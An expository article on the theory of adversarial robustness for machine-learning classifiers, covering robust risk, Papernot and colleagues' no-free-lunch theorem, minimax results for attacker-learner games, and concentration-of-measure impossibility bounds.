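# Limits on adversarial robustness with unlimited data and with finite samples

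## Robust error and its possible sources

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a machine-learning classifier mislabel it. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved the pixel values of a panda photograph up or down by 0.007, which matches the smallest bit of an 8-bit image file and is too small a change for a viewer to see. GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labelled the original a panda and the altered copy a gibbon. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces this example.

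Goodfellow and colleagues changed each pixel slightly in the direction they computed would increase the network's loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce). In a linear classifier with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by ε can shift the score by ε·m·n, so small changes to many inputs can add up to a large shift. One linear classifier told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate, which rose to 99% when the attack changed the pixels by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

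Defences have reduced robust error but not eliminated it, and theorists disagree about why some remains. Some have proved that, under certain conditions, no classifier can be robust to an adversary, however much data it is trained on. Others argue that robust classifiers exist but that current training sets are too small to learn them from.

### Standard and robust risk

A data distribution D produces pairs (x, y), an input and its correct label. A classifier, or hypothesis, h assigns a label h(x) to every input. The hypothesis class H is the set of classifiers that a learning algorithm chooses from, for example all networks of one architecture. The standard risk of h is its chance of mislabelling a fresh example:

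R(h) = P[ h(x) ≠ y ]

The perturbation set U(x) contains the inputs that the adversary may substitute for x. In the general treatment by Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, U can be any rule that gives each x a nonempty set. The usual choice for images is every image whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε. The robust risk is the chance that at least one permitted substitute fools the classifier:

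R_U(h) = P[ h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x) ]

Since U(x) normally contains x itself, robust risk is at least as large as standard risk.

A toy case shows how much standard risk and robust risk can differ. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true label is "plus" from 0.5 upward and "minus" below, and the adversary can move an input by at most 0.05. A classifier that matches these labels everywhere has a standard risk of 0, but its robust risk is 10% because the adversary can push any input between 0.45 and 0.55 across the boundary.

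No other classifier does better. Each input x between 0.4 and 0.5 can be paired with x + 0.1, which has the opposite label. The adversary can move both to the midpoint, x + 0.05, where any prediction is wrong for one of them. The pairs cover 20% of the inputs, so every classifier misclassifies at least 10% of inputs under attack. This 10% is the adversarial Bayes risk of the problem, the lowest robust risk that any classifier can reach. It would be 0 if the distribution had no inputs between 0.45 and 0.55.

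### What counts as a successful attack

It may seem odd to charge a classifier with 10% error when it is right about every possible input. The charge comes from a convention. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the literature by what it compares with the answer on the altered input z. With c for the true labelling, they found three conventions:

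- **Original label:** the attack succeeds if h(z) ≠ c(x). The classifier should recover the label that the input had before the adversary touched it.
- **Prediction change:** the attack succeeds if h(z) ≠ h(x). The truth plays no part.
- **Error region:** the attack succeeds if h(z) ≠ c(z). The altered input must be one that the classifier really gets wrong.

On the toy problem they give quite different verdicts.

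| Classifier | Standard risk | Original label | Prediction change | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus from 0.50 (the truth) | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Plus from 0.52 | 2% | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| Always plus | 50% | 50% | 0% | 55% |

The classifier that always answers plus is perfectly stable and useless, and prediction change gives it a perfect score.

The conventions coincide when the classifier is right on the unaltered inputs and no permitted change alters the true label. If only the second condition holds, the original-label and error-region conventions still agree. Invisible changes to photographs roughly satisfy the second condition, since a photograph of a panda still shows a panda after its pixels change by 0.007.

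In other cases, the two conventions can give very different measures of a classifier's robustness. Diochnos and colleagues trained a textbook algorithm on rules of the form "answer plus if all of these features are present", with 100 yes-or-no features drawn at random. The algorithm starts with all 100 features in its rule and removes any that a positive example lacks. When the true rule has 20 features or more, a random input has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of satisfying it, so the training set almost always contains no positive examples and the algorithm returns the full 100-feature rule. Changing that rule's prediction requires altering about 50 features on average. Reaching an input where it disagrees with the true rule requires altering about half as many features as the true rule contains. For a true rule with 20 features, that is roughly 10 alterations, a fifth of the number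 needed to change the prediction.

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region convention as the default, but most of the literature uses original labels, according to Gourdeau's thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023). Gourdeau also considers an adversary that may substitute any input. The best classifier is then a constant one under original labels, but the true labelling function under the error-region convention. Whenever the input determines its label, the true labelling function has an error-region risk of 0, so impossibility theorems under that convention can only apply to classifiers that already make some mistakes. Robust risk without a qualifier means the original-label version.

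### Known distributions and finite samples

A population-level analysis treats D as known, or the sample as unlimited. The robust risk of every hypothesis is then known, and the only question is how low it can be. The 10% in the toy problem is a population-level result. A finite-sample analysis studies how good a classifier the learning algorithm can find from n examples drawn independently from D.

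The difference shows up even where perfect robustness is possible. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over 0 to 0.4 (minus) and 0.6 to 1 (plus), and the adversary can move them by up to 0.1. A boundary at 0.5 has zero robust risk. If the training examples nearest the gap lie at 0.37 and 0.61, a boundary at 0.41 fits all the training data and has zero standard risk, but the adversary can move every minus input above 0.31 across it, so its robust risk is about 11%. An algorithm that must also correctly classify the permitted alterations of its training examples has to put the boundary between 0.47 and 0.51. If it picks 0.48, its robust risk is 2.5%. More examples near the gap would narrow this range toward 0.5.

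The standard framework for these questions is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A class H is PAC learnable if some algorithm reaches standard risk of at most η, with probability at least 1 − δ, from a number of examples that depends on η and δ but not on the distribution. The smallest number of examples that suffices is called the sample complexity. This basic version of PAC learning assumes that some member of H makes no errors.

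A class of classifiers is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, consider classifiers that answer plus inside one interval on a line and minus outside it. Different intervals can give any two points all four possible labellings, but no interval can label the outer two of three points plus and the middle one minus, so the VC dimension is 2. For straight lines dividing a plane, it is 3. If the VC dimension is finite, any algorithm that picks a member of the class that fits the training data can learn the class.

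Montasser defines robust PAC learning by replacing standard risk with robust risk. If no member of the hypothesis class H has zero robust risk, the algorithm must come within η of the best robust risk in H. This guarantee is relative to H, so the best robust risk could be 1% or 45%.

### Training against an adversary

The obvious recipe is robust empirical risk minimization (RERM): choose the hypothesis in H with the fewest robust errors on the training sample, where an example counts as an error if any z in U(x) fools the hypothesis. Nobody can carry this out exactly for a large network, so practitioners use adversarial training. It looks for network parameters θ that solve a min-max problem:

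minimize over θ the average of [ maximum over z in U(x) of loss(θ, z, y) ]

The adversary alters the input to maximize the loss, and the network is trained to minimize that maximum. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, approximated the inner maximum with projected gradient descent. Starting from a random point inside U(x), this attack moves each pixel in the direction that raises the loss, then brings the result back into U(x) if it has left. It takes 10 such steps on colour photographs. Training then updates the network's parameters on the altered images. An earlier, one-step version by Goodfellow and colleagues weighted clean and altered images equally. On handwritten digits, it cut the error under their own attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

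Unlike RERM, adversarial training uses a smooth loss instead of a count of errors, and both its inner and outer searches can stop short of the optimum. The limits of the inner search also affect measurement, because an attack can miss an input in U(x) that would fool the network. Robust error measured with an attack is therefore a lower bound on the true robust error over the same test images.

### Splitting robust risk into four parts

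Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the excess error of an ordinary classifier into what the class costs, what the finite sample costs and what inexact optimization costs. The same bookkeeping works for robust risk. Let B be the adversarial Bayes risk, h_H the member of H with the lowest robust risk, h_n the member that exact RERM would pick from n examples, and ĥ the classifier that training really produced. Then

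R_U(ĥ) = B + [R_U(h_H) − B] + [R_U(h_n) − R_U(h_H)] + [R_U(ĥ) − R_U(h_n)]

The equation always holds because the intermediate quantities cancel, so only the sizes of its terms are informative. The following invented numbers illustrate this for two tasks on which a trained network has the same robust error.

| Source of error | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution (adversarial Bayes risk) | 4% | 30% |
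| Hypothesis class | 6% | 6% |
| Limited sample | 25% | 2% |
| Imperfect computation | 5% | 2% |
| Robust risk of the trained network | 40% | 40% |

If the other terms stayed the same, unlimited data would reduce robust error from 40% to 15% on Task 1, but only to 38% on Task 2. An experimenter who knows only the 40% figure cannot tell which of the two tasks they are working on.

The terms also trade off against each other. A larger class brings the best hypothesis closer to the adversarial Bayes risk, but finding that hypothesis usually takes more examples. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, a review by Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), organizes current theory around the same three additions to the Bayes risk, mostly as an upper bound. In the basic form of this bound, the finite-sample term is twice the largest gap between true risk and training risk for any hypothesis in the class. Such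 a bound can be far above the actual error.

The sources of error are less fully accounted for in adversarial risk. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models*, point out that earlier generalization bounds for adversarially trained networks covered the error from finite samples and assumed that the class contained the target. They bound this error together with the error that arises when the class doesn't contain the target. Their bound is for networks that minimize the training objective exactly, so it includes no optimization error. They measure excess risk against the best smooth function or network in the class, which may be worse than the best classifier of any kind. With n examples, inputs of dimension d and a target of smoothness s, the main part of their bound shrinks like n to the power −s/(2d + 3s), up to a logarithmic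 factor. With d = 10 and s = 1 the exponent is −1/23, and halving that part takes 2²³, or about 8.4 million, times as many examples. This is a limit on what the proof guarantees, and the error on real data may shrink much faster.

The distribution and class terms are never negative. The computation term can be, because a search that stops early sometimes finds a hypothesis with more training errors but lower true risk. If ĥ belongs to H, however, the sum of the last two terms cannot be negative, since no hypothesis in H has lower true risk than h_H.

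Even that restriction does not apply to an improper learner, whose output may lie outside the class. Suppose a class consists of three classifiers, each of which the adversary can fool on a different tenth of the inputs. The best robust risk in the class is 10%. For any given input, at most one of the three can be fooled anywhere in the perturbation set, so their majority vote is always right and has robust risk 0. The class adds 10 points of risk, and the last two terms together subtract them. Montasser shows that for some classes, every learner confined to the class fails at robust learning while a majority vote succeeds.

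### Which terms are in dispute

In the impossibility arguments, robust error comes from the data distribution and the hypothesis class. Papernot and colleagues, in *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), assume enough data to make the error from finite sampling negligible. They prove a lower bound on the loss of every hypothesis in a class when the adversary has an attack that hurts even the best of them. Schmidt and colleagues reply that the error of actual networks comes from the limited sample. Their network fitted the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, even under attack, but reached only 47% accuracy on attacked test images.

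Both can be right about their own term, but they disagree about which one accounts for the error that experimenters measure. A large gap between training and test error does not settle it alone. In the first toy problem, where no classifier gets below 10% robust error, suppose the training set is 0.1, 0.3, 0.42, 0.61 and 0.9. A boundary at 0.5 has zero robust error on these five points and 10% on fresh ones. The robust generalization gap is 10 percentage points, but the limited sample added nothing to the test error, which is already at its minimum. The gap appears because the five examples happened to fall outside the region where the adversary wins.

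## The 2016 no-free-lunch theorem for adversarial learning

Papernot and colleagues made an early argument that robust error would remain even with unlimited data. Their 2016 preprint is mostly a survey that categorises attacks and defences, but it ends with two short theorems about attacks on a trained classifier. They took the name "no free lunch" from data privacy, where a similar result describes the conflict between keeping records private and keeping them useful.

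### Attacks as changes of distribution

Papernot and colleagues assume the learner has enough data to find h*, the member of the hypothesis class H with the lowest expected loss on the data distribution D. They make this assumption because many applications have that much data, and because too little data reduces accuracy even without an attack.

At test time the attacker replaces D with another distribution, D′. Write L(h, D) for the expected loss of h on examples from D. The attack is α-effective against H and D if

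min over h in H of L(h, D′) = min over h in H of L(h, D) + α

Different hypotheses may reach the two minima. Even a learner that knew D′ exactly and trained for it on unlimited data would have a loss α higher than that of h* without an attack. The definition does not limit D′, so the attacker may move inputs any distance and even change their labels. Describing small perturbations requires a further restriction that the attacker moves each input x only within U(x) and keeps its label.

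The first toy problem, with its true boundary at 0.5 and moves of at most 0.05, illustrates the definition. Let H contain every threshold classifier, meaning one that labels inputs plus from some point upward. Suppose the attacker swaps two groups of inputs, moving the minus inputs between 0.45 and 0.5 up by 0.05 and the plus inputs between 0.5 and 0.55 down by 0.05. The threshold at 0.5 now errs on 10% of inputs. A threshold at 0.45 errs on only 5%, because it labels the relocated plus inputs correctly, and no threshold does better. The swap is therefore α-effective with α = 0.05.

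An attack based on the pairing that gave this problem its adversarial Bayes risk of 10% does twice as much damage. The attacker moves all minus inputs between 0.4 and 0.5 up by 0.05 and all plus inputs between 0.5 and 0.6 down by 0.05, which makes plus and minus equally likely at every point from 0.45 to 0.55. Every classifier, threshold or not, then has at least 10% error, so α = 0.10.

Papernot and colleagues considered and rejected a weaker definition, under which an attack is effective if it raises the loss of the deployed classifier h* by α. The swap and the blend would both score 0.10 under this definition. They objected that more or better data can defend against such an attack. In their example, the class contains every classifier built from one or two straight lines. One of these is very close to the truth, but the original data lead the learner to a poor one. Using data from a different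 distribution or adding adversarial examples to the training set would lead it to a much better one. Neither remedy works against an α-effective attack, because even the best hypothesis for D′ has a loss higher by α.

The paper's example of a possible α-effective attack uses points in a plane. The true boundary between the classes is nearly straight where most of the data lie and sharply curved in one corner. A straight line has a low loss on D because few inputs fall in that corner. If the attacker draws every test input from the corner, no straight line has a low loss on the test inputs.

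### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 supposes that an attacker is present with probability q and uses an α-effective attack. Every hypothesis in H then has an expected loss of at least

L(h*, D) + qα

The proof takes any h in H and treats the two cases separately. Without an attacker, h loses at least L(h*, D), since h* is the best hypothesis on D. With one, h loses at least L(h*, D) + α, since by definition nothing in H does better on D′. Weighting the cases by their probabilities gives

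(1 − q) · L(h*, D) + q · (L(h*, D) + α) = L(h*, D) + qα

The bound also holds for a learner that picks at random among finitely many members of H. Its expected loss is an average of the members' losses, so it is at least as large as the smallest of them.

If the benign loss is 0.02, α is 0.30 and an attacker is present in one case out of ten, the minimum loss is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.05. The learner reaches this minimum only if a single hypothesis is best on both D and D′.

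Papernot and colleagues read the theorem as showing that any learner's loss rises as an attacker becomes more likely, but only the lower bound has to rise with q. For example, a hypothesis with a loss of 0.50 on D and 0.32 on D′ has a lower average loss as attacks become more common, though it is a bad choice when they are rare.

### Does the definition assume the conclusion?

Schmidt and colleagues object, largely correctly, that robustness is impossible by definition in this setting. The proof needs only a weighted average because it assumes that every hypothesis in H does badly on D′. The theorem does make explicit that neither more data nor randomizing over H will help. But it gives no reason to think that an α-effective attack exists for, say, photographs and convolutional networks. Papernot and colleagues leave open when such attacks exist and whether an attacker would have the resources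 to carry them out. They offer the picture of the sparse corner as a reason to expect many such attacks in practice.

How much the theorem rules out also depends on who labels the altered inputs. Papernot and colleagues open their argument with the error-region convention, remarking that nobody can manipulate a classifier that is right on every possible input, so adversarial examples only reveal inaccuracy. If the true rule labels the inputs in both D and D′, and H contains that rule, then the rule has zero loss on both distributions and α cannot be positive. Effective attacks therefore exist only against classes too simple to contain the true rule, and the error comes from the choice of hypothesis class. Under the original-label convention, every classifier has a loss of at least 10% on the blend, so the error comes from the distribution itself. Theorem 1 applies in both cases but does not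 distinguish between them.

The lower bound that Schmidt and colleagues prove has a similar logical form. In a model with two Gaussian classes, they construct a perturbation from the training sample, without looking at the classifier, and show that it defeats every learning algorithm that has too few examples. Unlike the obstacle in the 2016 theorem, this one goes away as the sample grows. They also prove that the damaging attack exists for a stated distribution, whereas the 2016 theorem assumes it.

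### Richer classes and their price

The second theorem in the preprint is more hopeful, though critics of the first tend to overlook it. Papernot and colleagues call a larger class H⁺ that contains H β-rich if, on every distribution, its best member has the lowest loss any classifier can reach and that loss is at least β below that of the best member of H. They conclude that if the attacker uses an attack designed for H, some member of H⁺ has an expected loss below L(h*, D) + qα − β. With the earlier numbers and β = 0.01, that bound is 0.04 instead of 0.05.

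No class can satisfy the condition as written under the usual 0-1 loss. For any h in H, consider a distribution that always produces the same input x with the label h(x). The loss of h on this distribution is 0, so no classifier can improve on it by β. The proof uses only the two distributions D and D′, so the natural fix is to require the improvement only on those two.

The proof's second gap is the assumption that the best member of H⁺ for D′ is also β better than h* on D. But a class can contain an excellent classifier for each distribution and none that is good on both. For example, if D′ reversed every label, the best classifier for one distribution would be the worst for the other. The argument works if a single member of H⁺ is β better than h* on D and β better than the best member of H on D′. This is plausible when the same true rule labels both distributions and some member of H⁺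 closely approximates that rule.

With these repairs, the theorem probably understates the benefit of the richer class. When the benign loss is 0.02, β is at most 0.02, so the guarantee is at least 0.03. The gain may be much larger under attack than without one. If the richer class lowers the loss by 0.01 on D and by 0.30 on D′, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.011, about a fifth of the minimum for the simpler class.

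Papernot and colleagues warn that Theorem 1 applies again if an attacker finds an effective attack against H⁺ itself. They also warn that "complexity is not free", because both theorems assume enough data to find the best hypothesis, and a richer class needs more data. A richer class may overfit a dataset of fixed size, so they advise searching for the right capacity by experiment.

Their argument therefore involves limited data only in this informal warning, although their list of contributions presents the theorem as a trade-off that arises when learning from limited data. They are closer to Schmidt and colleagues than the objection suggests, because both groups expect that a rich enough class could be robust and that the practical obstacle is the amount of data it needs. The theorem became less prominent in the group's 2018 revision of the survey, *SoK: Security and Privacy in Machine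 Learning*, where it appears in neither the abstract nor the list of contributions.

### One attack per classifier, or one attack for all

An α-effective attack is a single distribution that raises the minimum loss of the whole class. Theorem 1 assumes such an attack, but experiments on neural networks usually show something weaker. Projected gradient descent computes new perturbations for each network, so its success shows that each tested network is vulnerable to some attack, not that one attack works on all of them.

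In symbols, the two claims differ in the order of two operations. Write inf and sup for the minimum and the maximum, allowing for cases where a player can only approach the extreme value:

- lowest robust risk in H = inf over h of sup over attacks of L(h, attack)
- highest loss an attack can guarantee in advance = sup over attacks of inf over h of L(h, attack)

The sup inf never exceeds the inf sup, since an attacker who sees the classifier can ignore it. The sup inf can be much smaller. Suppose there are three classifiers, and an input x has the label plus, but the adversary may replace it with z₁, z₂ or z₃. All three classifiers label x correctly, and each errs on one replacement.

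| | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | wrong | right | right |
| Classifier 2 | right | wrong | right |
| Classifier 3 | right | right | wrong |
| Random choice of the three | wrong 1/3 of the time | wrong 1/3 of the time | wrong 1/3 of the time |
| Majority vote of the three | right | right | right |

An adversary who knows which of the three classifiers is running picks the replacement that classifier gets wrong, so each classifier has a robust loss of 1. An adversary who must commit first can draw one of the three replacements uniformly at random, so that each classifier errs with probability 1/3. No strategy guarantees a higher error probability, because at least one replacement must have a probability of 1/3 or less, and the classifier that gets it wrong errs with at most that probability. So the inf sup is 1 and the sup inf is 1/3.

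For this class, α is at most 1/3. Even when an attacker is always present, Theorem 1 guarantees only that the loss is at least 1/3, while every classifier in the class has a robust loss of 1. A learner who picks one of the three classifiers at random after the adversary has chosen a replacement reduces the loss to exactly 1/3.

The majority vote reduces it to 0. Theorem 1 covers random choices from H but not votes, which may lie outside H, so an attack that works against the three classifiers can have no effect on their vote.

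### When the order makes no difference

A minimax theorem shows that the two orders of play give the same value. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) proves one for learners who may pick a classifier at random from any given class. The attacker moves each input by at most ε, possibly at random, and cannot change labels. If the loss is bounded and meets a mild continuity condition, the lowest robust risk of any random choice of classifier equals the highest loss that an attacker can guarantee without seeing the classifier. A best attack chosen in advance always exists, but the learner may only be able to approach the best random choice.

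They illustrate this with inputs on a line. Half the examples are minus and lie at 0; the other half are plus and lie at −1 or 1 with equal probability. The adversary can move an input by up to 1. One classifier answers plus only below −0.5, the other only above 0.5. Each has a standard risk of 1/4 and a robust risk of 1, because the adversary can move each minus input to the side where that classifier answers plus, and each plus input to 0. If the learner picks between the two classifiers with equal probability, the attack on a minus input works half the time and the robust risk falls to 3/4. The adversary can guarantee the same 3/4 without knowing which of the two will be used, by moving each plus input to 0 and each minus input to −1 or 1 with equal probability.

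The theorem of Meunier and colleagues also partly settles what Papernot and colleagues left open. For attacks that keep labels and stay within ε, the largest possible α is the lowest robust risk achievable by choosing randomly from H, minus the benign loss of h*. In the three-classifier example, this is 1/3 − 0 = 1/3. An effective attack therefore exists exactly when randomizing over H cannot bring the robust risk down to the benign minimum. Evidence that every single network in a class is vulnerable does not establish that such an attack exists.

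Randomization is unnecessary when there are two labels and the learner may use any classifier. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove that the optimal adversarial risk is then the same whichever side moves first, for inputs that are vectors of real numbers. They also show that the learner has an optimal fixed classifier and the adversary has an optimal fixed pair of altered distributions, one per label. These choices form a pure Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its strategy alone.

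Both earlier examples on a line behave this way. In the first, the threshold at 0.5 has a robust risk of 10%, and the blend gives every classifier a risk of at least 10%. In the example with inputs at −1, 0 and 1, a classifier that always answers minus has a robust risk of 1/2, and an adversary who moves all inputs to 0 gives every classifier a risk of at least 1/2. The gap between 1 and 3/4 came from limiting the learner to two classifiers.

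Pydi and Jog leave open how far their result extends beyond two labels, but it cannot extend to all problems with three. Suppose three equally likely inputs lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each with its own label, and the adversary can move an input by half the length of a side. The adversary can then move any two inputs to the midpoint between them, but no point is within reach of all three. A deterministic classifier must give each midpoint one label, so it can protect at most one corner, and its robust risk is at least 2/3. A learner who tosses a coin between the two possible labels at each midpoint has a robust risk of 1/2. The adversary can guarantee a risk of at least 1/2 by sending each input to one of its two nearest midpoints at random. With two labels, this three-way conflict cannot arise because every conflict is between a plus and a minus.

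*Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) shows that the two orders also agree for a broad family of surrogate losses, the smooth losses used in training, again with two labels and an unrestricted learner. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) then uses this result to prove the equality for the count of errors, by bounding the robust risk above and below by two quantities that the earlier theorem proves equal.

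Frank and Niles-Weed also connect their theorem with transfer attacks, in which adversarial examples made for one network fool another. They prove that any optimal advance attack is also an optimal attack on every classifier that minimizes the robust surrogate risk. They take this to suggest that adversarial examples are a property of the data distribution and not of a particular model. They acknowledge that extending the result to real networks rests on the hope that trained networks come close to the minimum robust risk.

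### Attackers who pay for each change

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion about transfer. In their game the attacker pays a penalty, either for the share of inputs moved or for the average distance. They prove that no pure Nash equilibrium exists. From this they infer a "no free lunch" result for the attacker: an attack designed to work on all classifiers is strictly worse than one tailored to a known classifier. (The inference also needs both sides to have an optimal strategy, since equality could otherwise hold in the limit.)

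The penalty explains the disagreement, as the swap and the blend show. Against the threshold at 0.5, both attacks cause 10% error, but the swap moves 10% of the inputs and the blend moves 20%. Half the inputs moved in the blend never cross the threshold and serve only to make plus and minus indistinguishable between 0.45 and 0.55. An attacker who knows the threshold and is penalized for each moved input will therefore prefer the swap. A learner who expects the swap can reverse all answers between 0.45 and 0.55 and make no errors, which gives the attacker a reason to change the attack again.

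Pinot and colleagues also prove that, for any deterministic classifier, a random choice between two classifiers can do better against an attacker who is penalized for each input moved. The second classifier is the best reply to the attack on the first. On CIFAR-10, their mixture kept 55% accuracy under projected gradient descent adapted to mixtures, against 42% for a single adversarially trained network. Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures differently and report a gain of just over one percentage point. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. Both comparisons depend on the attack used, since a stronger one could lower the measured accuracies.

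How much computation the attacker needs is the part of the 2016 question that remains open. Meunier and colleagues note that finding the worst perturbations against a mixture is usually NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. An optimal attack chosen in advance must also work without seeing the classifier, and Frank and Niles-Weed say that how to calculate one is an open problem.

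## Impossibility arguments from high-dimensional geometry

Papernot and colleagues had to assume that a damaging attack exists. In 2018, several groups proved this for certain data distributions. Their proofs use concentration of measure, the property of many high-dimensional spaces that almost every point lies close to any set of non-negligible probability. The bounds apply to every classifier, regardless of the training algorithm or data.

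### Concentration of measure

A random point on the surface of a three-dimensional ball of radius 1 has a 55% chance of lying in the northern half or within 0.1 of it. In 1,000 dimensions, the chance is at least 99.6%. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses the bound that gives this figure for one of its theorems. The squares of the point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√n in size, or 0.03 for n = 1,000. Almost all points therefore lie near the equator, whichever direction counts as north.

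The ε-expansion of a set contains every point within distance ε of it. A space is concentrated if, for some ε that is small compared with typical distances in the space, the ε-expansion of every set with probability at least 1/2 has probability close to 1.

Isoperimetric inequalities identify which sets of a given probability grow least when expanded, which gives an exact lower bound on the growth of any other set. For a standard Gaussian distribution, whose d coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the sets that grow least are half-spaces, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Let Φ(a) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a. If a set has probability Φ(a), then its η-expansion, which contains every point within Euclidean distance η of the set, has probability at least Φ(a + η). *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error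 in Noise* (2019) gives a plain account of this case.

Suppose the set is a classifier's error region and has probability 1%. Since 0.01 = Φ(−2.33), at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 4.65. These distances don't depend on the dimension d, but the typical length of an input grows as about √d. A move of 4.65 is therefore longer than most inputs in two dimensions, but less than 5% of the typical length of 100 in 10,000 dimensions.

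The argument also works without an exact inequality, as Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, show. It has two steps:

1. Choose a distance b large enough that expanding any set of probability at least 1/2 by b misses less than 1% of the space. Suppose that fewer than half of all inputs were within b of the 1% error region. The remaining inputs would make up more than half of the space, and expanding them by b would still miss the whole error region. That contradicts the choice of b, so at least half of all inputs are within b of an error.
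2. Expand that half by b again. The result misses less than 1% of the space, so more than 99% of inputs are within 2b of an error.

### Bounds that start from existing errors

Diochnos and colleagues calculated how many bits an adversary must flip to cause errors when inputs are uniformly random strings of n bits. Suppose n = 10,000 and a classifier errs on the 1% of strings with the most ones. The number of ones averages 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50, so the errors begin at about 5,116 ones. Flipping up to about 117 zeros to ones brings half of all strings into the error region, and flipping up to twice as many brings in 99%. This region is a Hamming ball, the set of strings within a fixed number of flips of some centre. Among sets of the same size, Hamming balls expand least under a given number of flips, so any other classifier with 1% error is at least as vulnerable. In general,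 Diochnos and colleagues find that about 1.17√n flips raise the error from 1% to 50% when n is large, and prove an upper bound of 1.52√n for every n.

Mahloujifar and colleagues extend this to every normal Lévy family, a large class of concentrated spaces that includes spheres, cubes and Gaussians. For inputs with n independent coordinates of any kind, changing on the order of √n coordinates is enough. Their constants are worse than those from isoperimetric inequalities. They also apply the result to training data, since a sample of m independent examples is a point in such a space. For any deterministic learning algorithm, an adversary who replaces roughly √m of the examples with other correctly labelled ones can make an unlikely failure nearly certain.

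These bounds use the error-region convention, so they do not constrain a classifier with zero error. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example where such a classifier exists. The inputs lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere an input is on. The attack moves each input only along its own sphere, so the correct label never changes and the error-region and original-label conventions agree.

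A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million random test points. An adversarial attack still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues prove that if a classifier in n dimensions has accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is of order Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. In 500 dimensions, this expression is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for an error rate of one in 10 million, so making errors 100,000 times rarer little more than doubles the distance. They also trained 60 networks of three designs, and each network's measured distance was close to the largest possible for its error rate.

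More data can eliminate adversarial examples on the spheres. One of the three designs computes a weighted sum of squared coordinates, which suits the task. When trained on an unlimited supply of fresh examples, it reached zero error and had no adversarial examples on the spheres. When trained on one million examples, it made no errors on 20 million random points, but most of its 500 weights were outside the range needed for zero error, and adversarial examples existed. Schmidt and colleagues note that the distribution has only one unknown quantity, and they conjecture that the other networks struggled because of the model class rather than because the task needs much information.

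*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs another robust classifier for the same kind of data. The construction links any two points whose distance is at most slightly more than √2. In high dimensions, this links nearly all pairs on the inner sphere and almost none on the outer sphere, so the inner points form one dense cluster and the outer points stay isolated. Moving a test point slightly does not change this structure.

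### A bound from the cost of moving probability

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, replaces isoperimetry with a condition on each class separately. Let μ be the distribution of inputs in one class. The condition, Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality, requires that for every other distribution ν

W₂(ν, μ) ≤ σ · √(2 · KL(ν‖μ))

Here W₂ is the smallest root-mean-square distance that inputs must move to turn μ into ν, KL is relative entropy, and σ measures the natural noise in the class. Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres satisfy the inequality, as do smooth images of distributions that satisfy it.

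To apply this to robustness, let ν be μ restricted to the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. If the error rate on the class is err, the relative entropy is log(1/err), so an adversary can move the whole class into the error region at a root-mean-square distance of at most σ√(2 log(1/err)). For 1% error, this distance is 3.03σ. Dohmatob proves that accuracy falls rapidly once the adversary can move inputs farther than this. If it can move them by 5σ, accuracy on a class with 1% error drops to at most 15%. For a Gaussian class, the isoperimetric inequality lowers that bound to 0.4%, so the more general theorem is looser.

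The theorem uses the original-label convention, but it applies only to classifiers that make some errors on the class. If two Gaussian classes overlap, no classifier can be perfect on both.

Dohmatob also states a version for adversaries who may change every feature slightly, with a critical change √p times smaller for p features. This version cannot hold for every classifier. A counterexample is a Gaussian class with σ = 1 and 784 features, and a classifier that errs exactly when the first feature exceeds 2.33. Its error is 1% and the stated critical change is 0.11, but moving every feature by 0.11 raises the error only to 1.3%, because changing the other 783 features has no effect on the classifier's errors.

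### Bounds that cover perfect classifiers

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a generator g produces the images. It takes a random vector z of d independent standard normal numbers, called the latent vector, and turns it into an image g(z). Generative neural networks of the time worked this way. The generator is smooth in the sense that it has a Lipschitz constant L:

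‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ L · ‖z − z′‖

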